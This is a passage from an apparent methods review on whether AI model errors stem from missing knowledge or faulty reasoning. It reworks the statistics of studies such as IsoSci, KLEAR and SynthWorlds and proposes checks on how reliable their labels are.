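In a third pair, the solver must find the probability that a sample average falls within a certain range, first for people's oxygen intake and then for the concentration of a salt solution. Both problems use the same theorem, so they require nearly the same knowledge. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both, which is correct only for oxygen intake. For the salt solution, the range runs from 2.0 standard errors below the mean to 1.29 above it, so the probability is about 0.88. A model that solves both problems correctly will lose the mark for the salt solution. If thinking helped the model with both, *IsoSci* would record a gain on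 only one and attribute it to knowledge.

#### What the 91% measures

*IsoSci* counts a gain when a reasoning model, or a model with thinking switched on, solves a problem that its ordinary counterpart failed. It attributes 63 of the 69 gains (91%) to knowledge because they occurred on only one problem of a pair.

To interpret that figure, we need to know what coincidence would produce. The 63 single gains and 6 double gains add up to 75 problems gained. Five comparisons of 288 problems each make 1,440 chances, so the gain rate g is 75/1,440, or 5.2%. If a gain on one problem made a gain on its partner no more or less likely, the share of pairs with a gain on one problem only would be

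2g(1 − g) / [2g(1 − g) + g²] = 2(1 − g) / (2 − g) ≈ 97%

The 91% figure is slightly lower than we would expect if gains were unrelated to the structure that the problems share. It mostly reflects how rare gains were. If thinking had produced gains on half of all problems, and those gains were independent of the shared structure, the figure would have been 67%.

| Comparison | Gain on one problem only | Gain on both | Gain on both expected by coincidence |
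|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on and off | 17 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on and off | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 0.8 |
| All five | 63 | 6 | About 2 |

Gains came in pairs more often than chance would predict, which may mean that thinking sometimes helps with the shared procedure. This evidence is weak because four of the six double gains came from a single comparison.

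The calculation assumes that every response was valid, and many were not. Across the four benchmarks in its main experiments, *IsoSci* obtained usable answers from 8,408 of 10,926 requests (77%). In most of the rest, the model ran out of space before reaching an answer. On the paired problems, Qwen3-32B gave no valid answer to 88 of 288 with thinking on and 86 with it off. When *IsoSci* left out invalid responses in the three main comparisons, 38 gains remained on 758 problems, again a rate of 5%, so the objection stands for those comparisons. *IsoSci* did not run this check on the DeepSeek and QwQ comparisons.

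Two comparisons switched thinking on and off in the same model, and neither showed an overall benefit. Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems only with thinking on and 20 only with it off. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 8 only with thinking on and 9 only with it off. Because the gains and losses were nearly equal, they look like chance variation, and dividing the gains into knowledge and reasoning tells us little about either.

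The o3-mini comparison has a different problem. The program that extracted answers for *IsoSci* may have missed many of o3-mini's correct ones. GPT-4o-mini beat o3-mini by 25 points on the paired problems and by 19 on science questions from MMLU, where o3-mini scored 60%. But Li and colleagues measured o3-mini at 82–85% on science and mathematics subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark.

Matched pairs are still a good idea. A better experiment would check the answer keys, count the steps in both solutions, and have the model attempt each problem many times with and without thinking. If thinking improves inference, then when it raises accuracy a lot on one problem in a pair, it should also do so on the other.

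### Altered steps

A model can write out a solution that plays little part in producing its answer. To test for this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In a problem about buying apples, for example, they might change 3 apples to 7. A model that follows the altered step gets a wrong answer, while one that ignores or corrects it still gets the question right.

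It is tempting to use this as a test of what an item demands. If the answer survives the tampering, perhaps the model simply remembers it, and if the answer changes, perhaps the model was working it out. The results don't support that reading. The last three columns show how often each model followed the altered step to a wrong answer:

| Benchmark | Gemma's normal accuracy | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
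|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

GSM8K problems take several calculations, yet Gemma almost always recovered from an altered step. It was more than five times as likely to go wrong after such a change on MMLU, where many questions need no calculation. Within MMLU, that rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, which is close to pure recall.

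Jia and Mu conclude that the effect is larger on tasks that are harder for the model. Gemma answers 93% of the psychology questions correctly, so it can usually reach the right answer despite the altered step. When it is less certain, it relies on the text in its context. The arithmetic results support this, since changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on the harder multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The pattern is weaker in the DeepSeek model, whose training for reasoning seems to make it better at recovering from errors.

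The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that Gemma had followed the altered step in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The scoring program was less reliable on answers that were words or option letters. The order of the benchmarks stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

A more basic limitation for diagnosis is that Jia and Mu kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so there was no failure to explain. In some of their alterations, they stated that a wrong option was the answer. Those alterations test how suggestible a model is, much like the wrong guesses that Thapa and colleagues placed at the start of a model's answers.

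Other alterations come closer to separating knowledge from reasoning. On MMLU, Gemma went wrong 8.5% of the time after a step that negated a fact, and 24.5% of the time after one that reversed a conclusion. A model that corrects a false fact probably knows the true one, and a model that corrects a bad inference can probably make the right one. A tester could alter facts in some runs and inferences in others, and record which kind of error the model fails to correct on each question. Gemma's results only weakly support this method, because a reversed conclusion may be closer to the final answer than a negated fact.

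### Signals inside the model

If a model's internal processing differs between recalling a fact and working something out, it might be possible to tell the two apart without looking at its answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026) looked for such differences across 24 benchmarks. Before measuring anything, they classed each benchmark as centred on knowledge or on reasoning, according to what most of its questions require.

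They then gave the questions to Qwen2.5-7B without letting it answer, and took two measurements at each of the layers through which the model processes text. Attention entropy is higher when the model spreads its attention widely over the input rather than concentrating on a few words. Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's output values that are close to zero. They averaged these measurements over all the questions in each benchmark to get its profile.

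The profiles differed across benchmarks but did not separate knowledge from reasoning. They varied most clearly in the sparsity of the lower layers, where the mathematics benchmarks fell in the middle and benchmarks of both kinds had the lowest values. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The measurement largely reflected how the questions ended. When Wang and colleagues added the same ending, "Answer:", to every question, the order of the benchmarks changed a great deal (rank correlation with the original order, 0.37).

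In a second analysis, covering four multiple-choice benchmarks and three models, Wang and colleagues found a clearer contrast between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct option from a model's internal state just before it answered. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best classifier beat always choosing the most common answer letter by 69 points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA, which both centre on knowledge. The margins were 18 points on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, which centre on reasoning.

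One would expect this if a model can retrieve a fact before it starts writing but has to write to derive a result. But difficulty could produce the same contrast, because a classifier can't find the right option in a model's internal state when the question is too hard for the model. And much of Qwen's contrast comes from SciQ, since BioMixQA (22 points) differs little from LogiQA (18 points).

Wang and colleagues also measured Qwen's attention entropy while it was writing its answers. The entropy fluctuated more in wrong answers than in right ones on SciQ, MathQA and LogiQA. Since this happened on both kinds of benchmark, the fluctuations might help detect errors, but they don't show whether missing knowledge or faulty reasoning caused them.

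None of these signals can yet classify individual questions. The labels apply to whole benchmarks, and a benchmark centred on reasoning still contains questions that a solver fails for lack of a formula. The profiles are also averages, and two groups can have different averages even when most of their questions look alike. Wang and colleagues claim only that the patterns are associated with types of benchmark. To classify questions, researchers would need a label for each one, perhaps from a supplied-facts test, and would have to show that the signals predict those labels on benchmarks they had not used to find the patterns.

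One of their experiments is easier to apply to single items and needs no access to the model's internals. They removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and made "none of the above" the right answer. A solver who can produce the answer unaided should notice that it is missing. On SciQ, accuracy fell sharply for all six models tested, whereas adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference. So many of the models' correct answers had depended on seeing the right option. If a model gets an item right only when the correct option is shown, the tester should ask the question without options before trying to diagnose it.

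## Testing whether the classification can be trusted

Labels can look convincing and still be mostly noise. Five tests help detect this. It makes sense to start with the easiest, which is to repeat the classification, because labels that change when it is repeated are not worth testing further.

### Repeat the labelling on fresh attempts

The tester runs every condition again with the same solver and the same fact sheets, labels the items from the new attempts alone, and compares the two sets of labels. For two sets of labels,

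kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Some labels will change when the test is repeated because the items are close to the threshold. Under the rule used earlier, a four-option item counts as solved if the model gets it right in at least 26 of 40 attempts. An item that the model gets right 65% of the time will pass in about half of the tests, so a repeat will change its label about half the time. It is more honest to label such items undecided.

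The labels fail this test if kappa is not clearly above zero. A mediocre result also limits what the later tests can show. Suppose each run gives 90% of items the label they would get from unlimited attempts. If the errors are independent, two runs would agree on about 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²), and even a perfect second technique would match each run on only 90%.

Labels based on a single attempt per condition are the most likely to fail. *AuDiR* (Wei, Ma and Chen, 2026) uses 201 multiple-choice questions about sounds, such as how fast a passing car is moving. A model first gets only the recording, then the recording and the general rule (here, how motion changes pitch), and finally both of these and a written description of what can be heard. The first condition in which it answers correctly determines the label. If it first answers correctly when the rule is added, the label is "missing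 knowledge".

Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 29.3% correctly with the recording alone, 31.3% with the rule and 98.5% with the description. The first two scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the answers in those two conditions were unrelated, about 44 items would change from wrong to right when the model received the rule, and about 40 from right to wrong. The procedure would label the 44 "missing knowledge" and ignore the 40, even though the rule raised the score by only four items. Wei and colleagues warn that their labels describe patterns of responses and don't identify a unique cause.

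*FinEval-KR* (2025), a test of financial knowledge and reasoning, has a related problem. When a model gets a question wrong, a judge lists the knowledge it lacked and the model tries again with that knowledge supplied. *FinEval-KR* takes an improved second answer as proof that missing knowledge caused the error, but some models would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Having models retry half of the failed questions without the knowledge would show how often this happens.

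### Have a second person write the facts

A second person writes a new fact sheet for each item in a sample without seeing the first sheet, and the tester runs the with-facts condition again. The labels fail this test if they change clearly more often than they did when the tester repeated the run with the same sheet. If 10% of labels changed in that repeat and 30% change with the new sheets, most of the changes come from the choice of facts.

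Comparing the two sheets usually shows why an item's label changed. If one writer left out a fact, the tester can add it and run the item again. If one writer gave definitions and the other gave a finished formula, each label is right for the level of detail in its sheet, and the tester should report both.

The equivalent test for annotation is to add a second annotator, but what annotators read can matter as much as who they are. In *KLEAR*, two people and GPT-5.4 rated 60 Korean exam questions on two four-level scales, one for how specialised the required knowledge was and one for how hard it was to apply to the case. The kappas below give partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

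| Who is compared | Knowledge | Application |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 without a worked solution, and the people | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 with a worked solution, and the people | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Reading a solution brought GPT-5.4's ratings closer to those of the two human annotators on application but further from them on knowledge. With the solution, it rated the knowledge in 21 questions as school-level, while one annotator gave that rating to 14 questions and the other to 5. Even when overall agreement seems fairly good, annotators may disagree about where one level ends and the next begins.

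### Change the solver

Each label describes an item for a particular solver, so some labels should change with the solver. But it is suspicious when a weak model solves an item with the fact sheet and a much stronger model fails it with the same sheet. A few such cases may be real, but if there are many, the sheets, the answer keys or the labels probably contain errors.

Labels meant to describe a typical solver must pass a stricter test. The tester labels the same items with several models of similar overall accuracy, and the labels fail if the models agree little more than expected by chance. Li and colleagues selected the items in SciReas-Pro by comparing low and high reasoning effort, but using a different model for the selection produced a set more than twice as large, which is a reason for caution.

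If the labels will be used to choose aids for human supervisors, the last solvers to test should be people like those supervisors. A few dozen items are enough for a first check. The model's labels are useful here only if supplying the facts helps these people more on items that were recall-bound for the model than on items that were reasoning-bound.

### Compare techniques on the same items

Two techniques can each pass the repeat test and still measure different things, which a direct comparison can reveal. *KLEAR* comes closest to providing one. GPT-5.4 read the reasoning traces behind 5,808 wrong answers by three Korean models and classified each error. For 702 of the questions, the researchers then gave two of the models the required knowledge and let them try again. If the two techniques agreed perfectly, supplying the knowledge would correct every recall error and no application errors.

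| Type of error, according to the trace | K-EXAONE: corrected with the knowledge | Solar Open: corrected with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a fact incorrectly | 91.0% | 84.7% |
| Stated the right rule but misjudged when it applies | 75.9% | 78.9% |

The supplied knowledge corrected most errors of both types. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the two techniques would agree on 58% of K-EXAONE's errors and 53% of Solar Open's, giving kappas of about 0.15 and 0.06, which is close to chance agreement.

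Either technique could be wrong. GPT-5.4 may have misread the traces, or the supplied knowledge may have included the condition that the model had misjudged, so the model no longer had to infer it. Some answers would also have changed on a second attempt without any help. Whatever the cause, a researcher who sorted errors only by reading traces would have classed many errors that a fact sheet could fix as failures of application.

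Wei and colleagues compared two techniques by question family. They tested whether Gemini could recall the rule for each of their 18 families, then supplied the rule. As expected, supplying it helped more on families where recall was incomplete, but this doesn't show whether the two techniques agree on individual questions.

No published study seems to have compared the supplied-facts test, annotation and step counts item by item. An experiment to do so could look like this:

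- **Items:** 300 science questions without answer options, a third of them built so that the required facts and steps are known in advance. Experts check every answer key.
- **Solvers:** three models from different developers that each fail about two-thirds of the items, with the amount of thinking fixed.
- **Conditions:** closed-book, with one writer's fact sheets, and with a second writer's. Forty attempts in each condition make 108,000 attempts in all.
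- **Annotation:** three experts label each item from the question and a reference solution, without seeing any model's results. Two others count the steps.
- **Agreement:** for each solver, kappa between the supplied-facts label and the majority label from the annotators, leaving out items the solver answers closed-book. The full table of labels should accompany it, because kappa depends on how common each label is.

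Step counts are numbers rather than labels, so the experiment should test whether items with more steps have greater residual difficulty within each subject. With 200 failed items per solver, a kappa of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.12. The techniques fail the comparison if the kappa between them is far below the kappa between repeated runs of each one. In that case, at least one of them measures something other than the difference between recall-bound and reasoning-bound items.

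### Check what the labels predict

A useful label predicts what will help a model answer the item. Recall-bound items should gain more from reference material than reasoning-bound items do, and reasoning-bound items should gain more from extra thinking. The reference material must be new, such as a textbook chapter or a search tool, since reusing the fact sheets would only repeat the original test. The tester should measure the gains on fresh attempts.

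The second prediction is less certain, because thinking can also help a model recall facts. A better test is to calculate the gain from reference material minus the gain from thinking. This difference should be larger for recall-bound items than for reasoning-bound ones. If it isn't, the labels fail the test.

The medical questions that Thapa and colleagues labelled with their classifier allow a rough version of this test. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to write out its steps, and also tried giving it the two most similar questions, with their solutions, from the MedReason training collection.

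| What Llama did | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Wrote out its steps | 56.9% | 40.7% |
| Received similar solved questions | 57.3% | 43.5% |

The solved questions raised accuracy more on knowledge questions (8.9 points) than on reasoning questions (7.5 points), as the labels predict. But writing out steps also helped knowledge questions more. Compared with writing out steps, the solved questions added 0.4 points on knowledge questions and 2.8 on reasoning questions, the opposite of what the labels predict. Two other collections of solved questions gave differences in the same direction, but of only a point or less.

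This is weak evidence against the labels, because the solved questions contained reasoning as well as facts and the two groups came from different mixtures of benchmarks. Still, these results give no reason to think that a team could use the labels to decide whether a model needs reference material or more time to reason.

### Plant the demand in advance

All five tests compare labels with other imperfect evidence. A researcher who writes the questions can decide which facts and reasoning steps they require, then check whether a technique identifies those requirements.

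In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took connected facts from Wikidata and wrote 6,290 short documents about them, once with the real names and once with invented ones. In the invented version, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They also wrote 1,200 questions that each combine two to four facts, such as who gave their name to the city where a certain person was born. Both versions of a question require the same steps, but a model could have learned the facts beforehand only for the version with real names.

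The closed-book scores reflected this difference. On a 0-to-100 scale of how well an answer's words match the key, the six models scored about 20 on the real version and almost 0 on the invented one. When the models were given ten documents, including the needed ones and distractors, they did at least as well on the invented version as on the real one. On average, then, supplying the facts removed the difference in knowledge that Gu and colleagues had introduced.

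They attribute the better scores on the invented version to interference from what a model remembers about real people, which can distract it from the documents. A model that fails a real question for this reason, despite having the facts, would look reasoning-bound even if it could do the inference.

In a second task, models had to get from one page to another by following links. Supplying text did not remove the planted difference in this task. When models saw only the links, their success rate was about 30 points higher in the real world for GPT-5-mini and about 20 points higher for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Letting them read the pages narrowed these gaps by only 9.3 and 7.0 points.

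This is probably because the pages a model has opened don't contain everything that would help it find the next one. For instance, a model that knows Ghent is in Belgium can guess that Ghent's page will lead towards Brussels. Even with the text, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page in 35% of its steps in the real world. A tester who assumed the page text supplied all the facts would blame failures in the invented world on poor reasoning, when they came partly from missing knowledge.

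*KLEAR* does the reverse, keeping the knowledge fixed and requiring a harder inference. Its researchers listed the facts behind an existing exam question and had GPT-5.5 write new questions that rest on the same facts. In the easier kind, one rule applies, but the solver must judge whether the case meets its condition. In the harder kind, two or more rules compete, and the solver must decide which one governs the case. When the researchers only told GPT-5.5 to rely on the original question's knowledge, 20.4% of its questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% when they gave it the list. After automated checks and human review, 287 questions remained.

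On average, the supplied-facts test detected the difference built into the one-rule and competing-rule questions. Given three of the listed facts, seven of the eight models answered at least 83% of the one-rule questions correctly. On the competing-rule questions, scores with the facts ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how the facts relate, such as which is the rule and which is the exception, raised accuracy on the competing-rule questions by 2.9 to 15.3 points, with smaller gains on the others.

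Incomplete sheets may explain part of the difference. The lists contained 4 to 17 facts, typically 8, and the three facts were chosen without looking at the new question. This helps prevent leakage, but a question about competing rules is more likely to need a fact that isn't among the three.

Reading traces also detected the planted change. For 30 questions with new versions of both kinds, application errors made up 37.3% of the three Korean models' mistakes on the originals, 60.0% on the one-rule versions and 76.9% on the competing-rule versions. Yet in the same study, reading traces and supplying the knowledge barely agreed on which individual errors came from missing knowledge, so a technique can track planted demands across a group of questions and still be unreliable for any one of them.

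Neither study reports how often a technique labels a single planted question correctly. *SynthWorlds* would make this easy to measure. Both versions of a question require the same steps, so a model that has all the documents should succeed on both or fail on both. A tester could compare the share of pairs with different outcomes to the share that differ when one version is repeated. The comparison would show how often something other than the steps decides the result.

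### How label errors distort the totals

Even labels that pass these tests will contain errors, and the errors don't simply cancel out when researchers count the labels. For example, Thapa and colleagues' classifier had 81% agreement on a test set split evenly between the two labels. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, which gives a kappa of (0.81 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.62.

To estimate the true share of reasoning questions behind the 32.8% measured on 12,609 questions, suppose that the classifier correctly labels 81% of true reasoning questions and 81% of true knowledge questions. If the true share is t,

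0.328 = 0.81t + 0.19(1 − t)

which gives t = 0.138 / 0.62, or about 22%.

Another check on the classifier leads to a different answer. A medical expert labelled 50 questions that the classifier had called reasoning and 50 that it had called knowledge, and agreed with 85 of the 100 labels. If 85% of the labels of each kind are right,

t = 0.85 × 0.328 + 0.15 × 0.672

or about 38%.

| What is assumed | Knowledge questions labelled "reasoning" | Reasoning questions labelled "knowledge" | True share of reasoning |
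|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of each true type gets the right label | about 1,860 | about 530 | 22% |
| 85% of each assigned label is right | about 620 | about 1,270 | 38% |

Correcting for the 19% error rate lowers the measured share of reasoning questions, while correcting for the 15% rate raises it, because the two rates are fractions of different groups. The 19% is the fraction of questions of each true type that were mislabelled. Most questions are truly knowledge questions, so most of these errors are knowledge questions labelled as reasoning, which makes the measured share too high. The 15% is the fraction of questions with each label that were mislabelled. Most questions were labelled as knowledge, so most of these errors are reasoning questions labelled as knowledge, which makes the measured share too low.

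Neither estimate is secure. If the 22% were right, only about 55% of the questions labelled "reasoning" would be labelled correctly, and the expert would have been expected to agree with about 74 of the 100 labels, not the 85 observed. The 38% depends on the 15 disagreements being split evenly between the two labels. If all 15 questions were labelled "reasoning", the true share of reasoning questions would be 23%, and if all were labelled "knowledge", it would be 53%.

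MedXpertQA shows why a correction may not carry over to another benchmark. Its text questions already had labels, which class 76% of them as reasoning, while the classifier labels 68% as reasoning. The first correction method raises the 68% to 80%. The second lowers it to 63%, which is further from the benchmark's 76% than the uncorrected figure. The share of assigned labels that are right depends on how common each type of question is, so researchers should measure it on a random sample from the benchmarks they want to describe.

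Label errors also shrink differences between the groups. HuatuoGPT-o1, for example, scored 12.1 points higher on questions labelled "knowledge" than on those labelled "reasoning". Suppose that 81% of the questions in each labelled group belong there, and that the errors are unrelated to the model's scores. Each group's average then includes 19% of questions from the other type, which pulls the averages together:

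measured gap = (0.81 − 0.19) × true gap

The true gap would be 12.1 / 0.62, or about 19.5 points.

The classifier's errors are probably related to the scores. If the knowledge questions it mistakes for reasoning are mostly long and difficult cases, they raise the reasoning average less than the formula assumes, and the true gap is smaller than 19.5 points. The correction also doesn't account for the uneven mixture of benchmarks, which produced most of the original gap. Within MedQA alone, the correction only widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 points.
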